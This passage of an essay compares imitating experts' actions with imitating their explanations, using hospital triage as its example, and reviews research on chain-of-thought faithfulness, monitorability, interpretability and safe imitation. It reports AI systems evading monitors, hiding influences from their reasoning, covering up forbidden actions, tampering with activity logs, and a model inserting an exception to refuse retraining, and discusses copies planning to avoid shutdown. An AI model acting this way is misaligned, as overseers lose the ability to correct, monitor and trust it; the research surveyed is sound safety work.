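Models go through a lot more training after they learn about their values, much of it reinforcement learning for tasks such as coding. To check whether the benefits lasted through further training, Kutasov and colleagues trained small Claude models on documents about the constitution, then used reinforcement learning to reward harmless behavior. The models trained on the documents kept their advantage over one that wasn't.

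Baines and colleagues found the opposite when following the charter and seeking profit earned the same rewards. They compared models trained on the charter documents with models that hadn't seen them. After learning from example assignments, one charter-trained model followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than its counterpart. When the models learned the same task through rewards, without written thinking, the gap was only 8 points. Some models that did write out their thinking quoted the charter, used it to narrow down the choices and then picked the cheapest crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether these models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them.

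The most likely explanation is that the rewards in Anthropic's experiment favored the behavior described in the documents, while the rewards in the other experiment gave the models no reason to prefer the charter. OpenAI's models were trained on reasoning tasks with no safety training, and most of the effect of their documents disappeared. The effect of teaching a model reasons seems to last when later training supports them. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from cheating if its training rewards cheating.

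Reinforcement learning can also produce broad improvements. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded OpenAI models for showing good traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of tests, including in areas outside their training, and remained better when people tried to push them into bad behavior. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data weren't good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve. So better reasons in the training examples may be only one of several ways to get good behavior in new situations.

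### Anthropic's later assessment

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic team was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside models, and part of its work is now to find out why they misbehave. The post mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

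This assessment is useful evidence because it comes from people who see how Anthropic's models behave in practice, and they made it after the company had used the newer methods for several generations of models. But it is a general judgment rather than an experiment, and it doesn't address training on reasons specifically. It could be true even if reasons help a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on test-like dilemmas improved behavior mainly in similar dilemmas, and they presented the advice examples as an exception. Their tests covered only a few kinds of wrongdoing, and the model's scores on them don't show how it would behave in a real company's network.

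### Reasons that no expert gave

None of these studies tests whether tacit judgment is lost when a person puts it into words. People wrote a constitution, a spec or a list of traits, and language models wrote the examples and explanations. No one had to work out why an experienced professional made a particular choice, so no unexplained skill could be lost.

The dilemmas also suit this approach. Most people can explain why it would be wrong to blackmail Kyle, and a language model has been trained on many such explanations before its alignment training begins. The soybean pathologists found it harder to state how much each symptom should count. Good results on blackmail are therefore weak evidence about fields where experts decide better than they can explain.

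A model that writes the explanations may also change what they teach. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to write documents meant to make a model accept human correction, even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested exception that allowed a model to refuse to carry out changes it found abhorrent. Lundqvist noticed the exception only after the training failed to make the model consent to retraining. This is one person's account of one project, but such a change would be easy to miss in thousands of documents.

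If a hospital copied Anthropic's method, it would give a language model its triage guidelines and have it invent 10,000 patients, with a decision and a careful explanation for each. A system trained on these examples might apply the guidelines more sensibly than one trained only on the decisions. It might also handle a new disease better, because it would have learned what the guidelines are for. But it would learn to notice a patient's color only if the guidelines mentioned it or the language model included it in the examples.

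## Does the stated reasoning show an overseer what decided the action?

A triage system trained on explained decisions would write an explanation of its decision for every new patient. A senior nurse could read it and stop a bad decision before the patient left the hospital. This safeguard works only if the explanation shows what the system based its decision on. Its value also depends on how much an overseer could learn about a system that gives no reasons.

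### Overseeing a system that gives no reasons

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the British government's AI Security Institute divides oversight into auditing a system before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. For a system that imitates what experts do rather than how they explain it, most of the useful oversight has to happen in the audit.

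Developers can start by testing the copy on held-out cases, which are recorded decisions kept out of the training data. This estimates how often the copy agrees with the nurse about similar patients, but the estimate may not hold for different ones. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer arithmetic word problems without showing any working. The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and the model got 87.6% of new problems in that range right. On problems with 20 to 23 operations it scored about 18%, compared with about 15% for always answering zero. Even within the training range, it solved only 24.7% of the problems with exactly 15 operations, a weakness hidden by the average. A hospital should therefore check the copy's results separately for each kind of patient.

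The overseer can also have several nurses judge the same cases, and look closely at any case where the copy disagrees with most of them. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because nurses who trained together may share a mistake, and nurses judging from a chart can't see what the original nurse saw at the bedside.

The overseer can learn more by changing the chart. If raising the pulse from 92 to 130 changes the decision from "home" to "keep," the pulse affects the decision for that patient. If changing the patient's insurance does the same, the overseer has found a serious fault that an accuracy test could miss. Like switching the brake light on and off by hand, this gives direct evidence about causes. But the overseer has to think of a factor before testing it, and some factors matter only in combination. A chart with 20 yes-or-no items allows more than a million combinations, many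 of them describing patients who couldn't exist.

Interpretability researchers can also look inside the copy. A neural network's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers called activations, and the researchers try to work out what these represent. For example, they might train a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether a patient is pale. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. To find out, the researchers would have to alter the activations and see whether the decision changed.

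No one can yet use interpretability to get a complete account of a large model's decisions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on ambitious reverse-engineering in favor of methods that help with specific problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic.

Once the action copy is in use, the overseer sees only charts and decisions. The overseer can spot an order to send home a patient with a temperature of 40 °C, but an order to send home a gray-faced patient with a normal pulse looks like hundreds of correct ones. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's chain of thought can catch misbehavior far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs.

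### Does the action depend on the thought?

Imitating explanations could help oversight mainly by letting someone read a bad plan before the system carries it out, as Hu and Clune did when they halted their agent. Suppose the triage system writes "ward's full, pulse okay, home," where a system that imitates only actions would output just "home." A senior nurse who reads the full note can stop the discharge, and also learns that the system is weighing bed space against patients' needs.

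When MIRI proposed collecting authors' thoughts for its Visible Thoughts Project, a reader objected that a model might predict the thoughts and the story through unrelated mechanisms, in which case the thoughts would show nothing about how the model chose what to write. Another reader suggested that the order matters, because a thought can shape a passage that comes after it but can only rationalize one that came before. But a thought that comes first may still not influence the story, so the stronger reply was a proposal to edit the thought and see whether the story changes to match.

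A hospital could run the same test. Suppose a patient's readings are normal and the photograph is too dark to show any color. The system writes "color's fine, pulse okay" and chooses "home." The overseer replaces the remark with "don't like that color" and has the system continue from there. If the probability of "keep" rises from 5% to 90%, the decision depends on the remark. If it rises only to 6%, the system has learned to write remarks and make decisions without basing the decisions on the remarks.

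This test is fair only if the photograph is unclear. If it clearly showed a healthy color, a good system might rightly ignore the false remark, as a nurse would after looking again.

A system can pass this test and still hide what decided the case. In the notation of the two-part model from the first section, the probability that it keeps a patient with chart $s$ is

$$P(\text{keep}\mid s)=\sum_{r} p_{\phi}(r\mid s)\;\pi_{\psi}(\text{keep}\mid s,r)$$

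The chart affects which remark $r$ the system writes, and it can also affect the action directly. Editing the remark tests only whether the action responds to $r$.

Suppose the system keeps 90% of patients after writing "don't like that color" and 5% after writing "color's fine." It writes the first remark for 20% of insured patients but only 5% of equally sick uninsured ones. It therefore keeps 22% of the insured patients and about 9% of the uninsured. Each decision depends on the remark, so the system easily passes the editing test, but no remark mentions insurance.

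An overseer therefore needs more than one comparison.

| What the overseer changes | What stays the same | What a different decision would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The remark | The chart | The decision depends on the remark |
| One item in the chart | The remark | The item affects the decision without going through the remark |
| One item in the chart, after which the system writes a new remark | The rest of the chart | The item matters, even if no remark mentions it |

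Only the last comparison would expose the insurance bias. Like the tests of an action copy, it requires the overseer to already suspect that insurance affects the decision.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

Researchers have tested whether language models' stated reasoning reveals what decided their answers by planting an influence in the question. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favored one option. In cases where adding the hint switched the model's answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

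For the triage system, the hint might be a note in the chart that a senior doctor expects to discharge the patient. If that note changes the system's decision from "keep" to "home" and the system writes only "pulse okay," its explanation omits the deciding factor. The students who named Tide after memorizing "ocean-moon" gave similarly incomplete explanations, but a model's omission needn't have the same cause.

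*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses a later variation of this method, in which the planted influence may be an answer hint, a stored fact about the user, or a suggestion that favors the wrong moral judgment. A separate monitor tries to detect the influence from the model's reasoning, without seeing its final answer.

These tests are somewhat noisy because a model sometimes changes its answer by chance, which leaves no influence for its reasoning to mention. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a filtering method to make the results less sensitive to such cases. A low score means only that the reasoning often omits this kind of influence. The same reasoning might still show accurately how the model worked out a dose.

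### Reasoning that helps without being right

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained only on correct reasoning would write correct reasoning, using 30-by-30 mazes. The expert was a search program that repeatedly explored the square with the lowest sum of two numbers, the steps taken to reach it and the estimated distance left. The program logged each square it considered, along with both numbers. The researchers trained language models with half a billion parameters to write such a log and then a route, and they could check every line against the rules of the search.

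The models trained on search logs and routes solved more mazes than models trained on routes alone, but they often produced an invalid log before a correct route. The researchers then trained other models on logs swapped between mazes, so that each correct route came with a search of a different maze. These models performed about as well as those trained on matching logs, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Reinforcement learning made the models more accurate without consistently making their logs more valid.

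The log improved the model's performance even when its content had nothing to do with the maze, possibly because writing anything gives a model more computation before it answers. An improvement from training on reasoning is therefore not evidence that the reasoning means what it appears to mean. This is a stronger version of the objection to MIRI's project.

That explanation doesn't fit the arithmetic study by Puduppully and colleagues, which also included models trained on working. Some models learned from correct working, some from working for another problem, and some from correct working with its opening sentences scrambled. In the version below, scrambling made about a fifth of the text unreadable.

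| Training text | Up to 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct working | 100.0% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Opening sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| Working from another problem | 81.7% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No working | 87.6% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

In arithmetic, swapped working was worse than no working on familiar problems and useless on longer ones. The content therefore mattered, though it seemingly did not in the mazes, and the two studies don't explain the difference. Scrambling the working did no harm, even though none of the scrambled working passed the researchers' checks, so a model can evidently benefit from text that a person can't follow.

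The most worrying result for an overseer is that the model trained only on correct working more often reached correct answers through invalid working as problems required more operations. Among its correct answers, the working was invalid 0.5% of the time for problems with 15 operations, 7.5% for 20 and 31.6% for 23. About half of the invalid working at 23 operations contained no errors of form or arithmetic, so a reader could find the mistake only by comparing the working with the problem.

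A model could make such a mistake in one of the study's examples, where each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 of another organ. To count the organs in a manatee, the model should add 21 glands to 18, but it gets the same total if it adds the 21 manatees instead. A triage system could similarly cite yesterday's pulse when today's happens to be the same, and a reviewer who read only the note would find nothing wrong with it.

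The model had no incentive to conceal anything, and its training data contained no mistakes. Its working became less reliable only because the problems became less familiar, which is also when an overseer would most want to rely on it. Puduppully and colleagues caution that invalid working doesn't prove the model did no useful reasoning internally. Their models, with 124 million parameters, are also tiny by current standards.

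Puduppully and colleagues also found that a habit that looks like planning can come from the training data. Earlier researchers had noticed that models trained on these problems wrote only the steps they needed, and took this as a sign of planning. But in every training problem, the question was about the last quantity in a chain of calculations. When Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of a problem and asked about a different quantity, unnecessary steps appeared in 3.7% of correctly answered problems with 20 operations, up from 0.4%. In problems with more irrelevant information, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Nearly all of the extra steps belonged to the calculation for the original question. Most solutions still had no extra steps, but nobody could have found the habit by reading solutions to the usual questions.

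### Clear explanations and useful ones

An overseer also has to be able to follow the reasoning. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four models on questions about overlapping events, using different kinds of reasoning text. These included long reasoning from DeepSeek's R1, summaries of that reasoning, explanations another model wrote afterwards, and short program-generated derivations that were certain to be correct. A separate group of 25 people rated each kind.

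R1's own reasoning produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, but people found it the hardest to read. When asked whether they could follow each step, they rated it about 3.5 out of 5 on average. The program's derivations were the easiest to understand, with an average of 4.8, but were among the least useful for training.

A hospital that chose its training text for accuracy might therefore get explanations that its senior nurses struggled to use. It could have another model summarize them, but a clear summary might mislead the nurses about what decided the answer. The explanations written after the answer was known came from a different model, yet people rated them about 4.3 out of 5 for helping them understand why the original model had reached its conclusion. The raters were judging how clear the text was and could not tell whether it described what had produced the answer.

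### When the model has to write its reasoning down

Reading a model's reasoning can still be useful. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes, so it can make more progress on a long problem by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. If a harmful plan is too complicated for the model to work out internally, some of it should appear in the text.

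Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call reasoning written in human language an opportunity for AI safety, because overseers can check it for an intention to misbehave. They accept that some misbehavior will go unnoticed and warn that developers' choices could remove the opportunity. In the same year, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues reported that models struggle to evade monitors when the task requires a chain of thought.

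A model may need to write out some of its reasoning to complete a task without needing to write out all of it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes questions about influence (why a model gave an answer) from questions about process (what steps it took). A system calculating a drug dose might have to write out each multiplication without having to write that it chose the drug because of a line in the chart favoring it.

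Triage is a hard case for this argument. A nurse may judge a patient's appearance in a few seconds, without reasoning in steps. A model that copies this judgment could probably also make it without writing anything, so the overseer couldn't count on seeing the real basis in the text. The argument is much stronger for a treatment plan that takes many hours to work out.

### How readable models were in late 2026

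The range of tasks that models can do without written reasoning grew quickly in 2026. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported AISI's finding that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, AISI measured the difficulty of math problems by how long they would take a strong student in math competitions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The models AISI had tested before could only solve problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. Many of the judgments a hospital might want to copy take an expert much less than 40 minutes, though the time a student needs for a math problem is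 a poor guide to how hard a medical judgment is for a model.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) helps explain the change. It found that models whose pretraining made them better at predicting text could do more without a chain of thought, and that some design changes had the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence for the first finding and called on all the leading companies to publish their figures. This is awkward for explanation imitation because pretraining is itself a kind of imitation, and a model that gets better at it depends less on writing its reasoning where an overseer can see it.

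Models also gained more control over what they write. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (March 2026), models had to solve problems while obeying a rule about their reasoning, such as discussing genetics without the word "chromosome." Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final answers. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the low rate for reasoning as reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily hide things in it.

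By December, AISI had found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content when explicitly told to, although they still had trouble doing so across tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

Researchers disagree about what increases this control. The March study found that models had less of it after more reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's November study found that both reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase it. Control is also an imperfect guide to what a monitor will miss. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared the two across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kinds of control and monitoring tested.

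An overseer who gave up on written reasoning and monitored only a model's actions would be relying on a method that is also getting weaker. In AISI's simulated tests, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that couldn't see their reasoning, though the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

Written reasoning still exposed some serious misbehavior. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, but their reasoning remained transparent as they did. The independent evaluator METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehavior is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

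### Translating what the model doesn't write

If models do more of their reasoning internally, overseers may have to read it from the models' activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses to translate activations into ordinary language. One language model receives activations and writes a description of them. A second model receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. The two are trained together and scored on how closely the reconstruction matches the original. Leaving something important out of the description should make the reconstruction worse.

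Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The translations revealed cases in which the model had apparently recognized that it was being tested but hadn't written this down. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

Such confirmation is necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. The second model might recover the right numbers from a description that would mislead a person. An overseer therefore has to test the translation like any other stated account of a decision. Even so, Lindsey argues that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly, because models' written reasoning may come to reveal less of their thinking.

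The method could also make some action copies easier to oversee. If a hospital trained a language model to answer only "home" or "keep," a translation of its activations might show that it was taking the number of free beds into account. The method wouldn't work for a small network trained only on charts, since both translating models begin as copies of the language model they describe.

### Two gaps between the judgment and the note

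A system's explanations can mislead an overseer who hopes to learn the expert's reasons from them, for two reasons. Experts may not fully explain their own judgment, as when surgeons leave out most of their critical decisions while teaching. The model's explanation may also fail to reflect the computation behind its action, as when a model follows a hint without mentioning it.

Either gap can occur without the other. The program that searched the mazes recorded every step exactly, but models trained on those records still wrote invalid explanations. Conversely, a model could faithfully apply a nurse's stated rule about the pulse, and the overseer still wouldn't learn that the patient's color had actually worried the nurse.

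When both gaps are present, they can add up. Suppose the nurse's explanation includes the deciding factor in 60% of cases, and the system's explanation includes what decided its own action in 70%. Both do so in 30% to 60% of cases, depending on how much the failures overlap.

A system can learn to give unfaithful explanations by imitating an expert accurately. If a nurse reacts to paleness but always cites the pulse, a system trained on the patient photographs and the nurse's notes and decisions will learn to do the same. Its explanations will then misstate what decided its actions, and more training on the same data would make the mismatch more consistent.

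The overseer could discover the mismatch by editing the photographs. If making patients look paler changes the decision from "home" to "keep" while the notes still cite the pulse, the notes omit something that affects the decision. The hospital could then ask the nurse directly about color. The nurse might readily notice the cue once someone pointed it out, as Polanyi observed of people who responded to cues without knowing it.

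## Which kind of copy fails more safely, and can the two be combined?

A system that bases its decisions on a patient's color but cites the pulse may still decide well. Its false explanations matter most when it makes a bad decision, because they affect whether anyone notices. Systems that copy what experts do tend to fail in different ways from systems that copy how experts explain it, so a hospital choosing between them should consider which mistakes its staff could catch. The hospital could also run both and use each to check the other.

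### How each copy goes wrong

An action copy inherits whatever the expert does, including behavior no one would approve of. If a nurse takes some patients' pain less seriously than others', the records contain that bias and the copy learns it. The copy may also acquire an aim the nurse never had, such as keeping beds free. Neither fault is visible in an output of "home" or "keep."

The copy's probabilities also don't reliably show when a case is unlike those it learned from. Suppose it gives "home" a probability of 97% for a patient with a new disease. When it gives the same probability for patients with familiar diseases, the hospital can check whether the nurse sent about 97 in 100 of them home. The hospital can't check this for the new disease because there are no past decisions about it.

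An explanation copy can go wrong by reasoning too far. Suppose the ward is full and one patient is an 85-year-old who can't stand up. The system writes that patients with normal readings can recover at home, that this patient's readings are normal, and that the patient lives ten minutes away. Each remark resembles something a nurse once said, but the system concludes that the patient should go home. A nurse who reached that conclusion would reject it, then look for the mistake in the argument. The system may have no examples of this to learn from, because nurses rarely write down arguments they dismissed at once.

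It can also learn to rationalize. People who write notes after a decision tend to give reasons their colleagues will accept. A system trained on these notes gets practice finding an acceptable reason for any decision, including a bad one.

An action copy usually stays closer to what the nurse has done before, so it is safer when the patients are similar to past ones and the hospital can check what happened to them. An explanation copy may apply one bad argument to hundreds of patients, but a reviewer who spots the argument can correct all of those decisions together. The reviewer will miss it if they find the notes convincing, so they should assess each patient before reading the note.

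### When people can't defend their objections

Copying an expert's tendency to balk is only worthwhile if the expert's unexplained objections are sound. Moral psychologists have studied such objections. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argued that moral reasoning usually doesn't cause moral judgments, and that people construct it afterward.

The best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex while on vacation in France. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the experience, keep it secret and decide not to do it again. Most people say this was wrong but have trouble explaining why. If they mention birth defects, for example, the experimenter reminds them of the contraception. In the original experiment, 80% of participants objected at first, and 68% still objected after failing to defend their view. Haidt and two colleagues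 named this moral dumbfounding. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* quotes their definition: "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons."

Critics, in that 2015 paper and elsewhere, reply that most people do have a reason, which is that they aren't convinced the siblings' behavior was harmless. The story says that nothing went wrong, but readers may doubt this, or may think the siblings took a reckless risk and got lucky. On this view, people object because they sensibly judge the behavior to be dangerous, and the experimenter refused to accept that answer.

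Researchers have reported similar unexplained objections to homosexuality, and many people now regard those objections as prejudice. A person who still objects after hearing every counterargument may therefore be responding to a real danger or only to a taboo, and may not know which.

A system that copied people's verdicts would keep both kinds of objection, while one that acted only on reasons it could defend would drop both. Kahneman and Klein's test for trusting intuition doesn't help much with moral questions, because nobody gets clear feedback on whether their judgments were right.

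A hospital can treat an unexplained objection as a reason to have someone else look, without first deciding whether the objection is wise. If a nurse is uneasy about sending a patient home, getting a second opinion may only keep the patient in bed for another hour. The hospital should also get a second opinion when the unease favors giving less care, such as when a nurse doubts a patient's pain but can't say why, because simply following that objection would be dangerous.

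### Could a copy plan further ahead than the person?

An unintended aim would be more dangerous in a system that plans. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, points out that human decisions come from planning, so a flexible model that favors simple solutions and is trained to copy those decisions should learn something like the planning process. But it probably won't learn exactly the right process.

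In Krueger's example, a person plans a limited time ahead, but the copy learns to plan without a limit. This copy might try to gain resources or avoid being shut down, because both help with almost any long-term goal. Krueger later clarified that the concern is superhuman planning, which may be simpler to describe than human planning with its limits. In the hospital, a nurse planning to the end of a shift might keep two beds free for the evening, but a copy with no time limit might turn patients away for weeks to prepare for an epidemic.

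Cohen and Hutter reply that a perfect planner would fit the data poorly. Such a planner might take over the world just to make sure it succeeds, and even people's most careful work is easy to distinguish from that. A model could describe people as ordinary planners in most contexts and perfect ones in a few, but describing them as human throughout is simpler. It is also unclear how developers could end up with a dataset of only perfect plans, since people generally can't recognize them.

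This reply is strongest where the records include decisions that depend on how far ahead someone plans. If the nurse regularly fills the last bed, a model that hoards beds won't fit the records. The reply is weaker where short-term and long-term planners would have made the same recorded decisions. A copy that planned for a month instead of a shift could also do a lot of harm without causing human extinction.

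They also consider the possibility that the model contains a hidden planner, which imitates people well during training so that it can pursue its own goal later. They argue that during training this planner would do nothing useful except approve the output of the part of the model that did the imitating, so training would tend to replace it with something that improved the predictions. They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

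Krueger is also unsure how serious the problem is. Small mistakes in copying a person may be harmless, and developers might be able to choose models that don't learn to plan. Neither side offers experiments. If a copy that writes out its reasoning did plan too far ahead, it might reveal this by mentioning next month's patients, while the only sign from an action copy would be that it sent more people home.

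### Copying how a person deliberates

Paul Christiano has proposed imitating a person's careful deliberation instead of their quick decisions. In his example, Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine, which answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH," and proposed it as a precise definition of a person's enlightened judgment.

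A nurse with this kind of help could ask what might make someone look gray despite a normal pulse, and the copies could split that question into smaller ones. In practice, a model would have to predict the copies' answers. Christiano was unsure whether the result would still reflect the person's judgment, and expected that a more guarded person would make the system safer but less capable. *Current thoughts on Paul Christiano's research agenda* objects that no existing model of agents shows that such a scheme would work.

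HCH can fail in the same ways as other explanation copies. If a question doesn't include the patient's photograph, none of the copies can object to the color. A long argument could also reach a conclusion that no nurse would accept, because each copy sees only part of the argument. In a discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, one commenter worries that people, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. That worry applies to HCH because nurses don't normally answer one of ten thousand fragments of a question.

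Another of Christiano's essays, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, tries to solve the block-stacking problem, in which a slow robot imitates a person best by toppling the pile. Its solution is to make the person easier to imitate. An evaluator tries to tell the person's attempts from the robot's, while the person and the robot each try to pass for the other. The person also has to succeed every time, so they learn to stack the blocks slowly, and the robot can then match them by stacking them successfully too.

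Nobody rewards the robot for results in the world, so it has no incentive to find dangerous shortcuts. But it can learn only what it and the person can both do in the same way. If the person can only walk and the robot can only crawl, the method can't teach the robot to reach a destination. Similarly, if the triage system had no camera, a nurse who wanted to be easy to imitate would have to stop relying on patients' color.

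### An imitator that asks for help

When a mistake would be irreversible, a system should ideally get help before it acts. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that nearly all learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. It recommends giving high-stakes AI systems a designated supervisor to ask, but knowing when to ask is difficult.

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues propose asking when plausible models of the expert disagree. Their imitator starts with many candidate models and gives more weight to those that better predict the expert's decisions. Before each decision, it looks at the models that still have enough weight to take seriously. For each possible action $a$, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models gives:

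$$P(\text{imitator chooses } a)=\min_{\pi\in \text{plausible models}}\pi(a\mid h)$$

Here $h$ is everything that has happened so far. These minimums often add up to less than 1, and the imitator defers to the expert's decision with the leftover probability. The table shows how this works with two plausible models of the nurse.

| Patient | Model A: chance of "home" | Model B: chance of "home" | Imitator sends home | Imitator keeps | Imitator asks |
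|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 90% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| New disease | 95% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 75% |

The rule distinguishes uncertainty about the nurse from inconsistency in the nurse's own decisions. If every plausible model predicts that the nurse keeps half of a group of patients, the imitator keeps half of them at random and doesn't ask.

The parameter $\alpha$ sets how cautious the imitator is. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it, so a smaller $\alpha$ makes more models count as plausible. If the true model of the expert starts with weight $w$, it remains plausible forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. As long as it does, the imitator's own choices converge on the expert's. Events that would have been extremely unlikely with the expert in charge remain unlikely with the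 imitator in charge.

Unlike DAgger, this imitator doesn't need to make mistakes and start again. Cohen and colleagues compare a driving system that gets a new car after every crash with one that has only one car, and their guarantee covers the one-car system.

They also prove that the imitator asks less and less often. If $q_t$ is its probability of asking at step $t$ and $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, then

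$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} q_t^3\Big]\ \le\ |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

The sum is finite, so the imitator can't keep asking at a constant rate forever. The limit can still be too large to help a hospital plan its staffing. With two actions, $w=0.001$ and $\alpha=0.00001$, the true model stays plausible with a probability of at least 99%, but the right-hand side is about 48 billion billion.

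The imitator did much better in a simulation of a travel agency choosing restaurants for three fussy clients. It started with about half a million candidate models of the employee it was imitating. Over 32,768 steps, it had to make about 12,300 recommendations and asked for help with an average of 487 of them, or about 4%. The clients could quit if the choices stopped matching their tastes, but none did in 20 runs.

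The guarantee requires the true model of the expert to be among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues accept is often unrealistic. It also requires a good choice of $\alpha$, which depends on the unknown $w$. The strongest results assume that an action has the same effect whether the imitator or the expert chose it. The expert must also be available whenever the imitator queries them.

The imitator also won't ask about a cue missing from its records, such as a patient's paleness. With enough data, every plausible model will predict the same overall rate at which the nurse keeps patients with those readings, so the imitator will choose at random instead of asking. The guarantee doesn't apply, because the nurse's decisions depend on something outside the history the imitator sees.

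Asking for help may be especially useful when developers combine imitation with optimization. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues explain why a penalty for departing from an imitator doesn't reliably restrain a reward-seeking agent. In a new situation, an ordinary Bayesian imitator, which averages its models' predictions, must give some probability to actions the expert would never take, because it has too little data to rule them out. The agent can exploit this because the penalty for such an action can be small. If the imitator gives the action a probability of 1%, an agent that is certain to choose it incurs a one-time penalty of only $\ln 100$, or about 4.6.

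Cohen and colleagues prove that after a simple event that has never happened before, an agent can get nearly the highest possible reward for a small penalty, however safe the expert is. More training data helps extremely slowly. If the imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns it, instead of an average, then an action with zero probability under even one of those models gets a probability of zero, and the penalty for choosing it is infinite. Cohen and colleagues recommend this in theory, but they couldn't test it because the exact method takes too much computation.

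### Finding the reasons an expert left out

A hospital that has both a nurse's decisions and the nurse's reasons can train one system on both, as Thought Cloning does. It can also use the decisions to test the reasons, by training one model to predict the decisions from the nurse's notes and another to predict them from the notes and the patients' photographs. If the first model is right on 90% of new cases and the second on 96%, the photographs contain something related to the decisions that the notes leave out. Random inconsistency can't explain the difference, because photographs wouldn't help predict it.

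The hospital could then show the nurse the cases that only the model with photographs got right, and ask what was different about them. This would focus the interviews on the decisions where something is missing. This method wouldn't reveal a cue that appears in neither the notes nor the photographs.

When the experts aren't available to ask, a language model can try to infer what they left out. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat published text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini expand mathematical web pages with the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each passage. They then continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the expanded pages.

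| Text used for further training | Score on MATH, a set of competition problems |
|---|---|
| Original pages | 5.7% |
| Step-by-step paraphrases | 19.4% |
| Original pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4% |

The small model could also learn to infer thoughts itself. It improved over at least three rounds of training on its own inferences, and improved more when it generated several candidate thoughts for each passage.

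These thoughts are a model's guesses, and Ruan and colleagues had no recordings of the authors' thinking to check them against. That matters less in mathematics, where a valid derivation is useful even if the author reached the result another way. But a model asked to explain why the nurse kept a patient with a pulse of 92 might easily give the pulse as the reason. A hospital that trained its system on thousands of such guesses would be teaching it to rationalize. Before training, the hospital could compare the guesses with some think-aloud records that the model hadn't seen.

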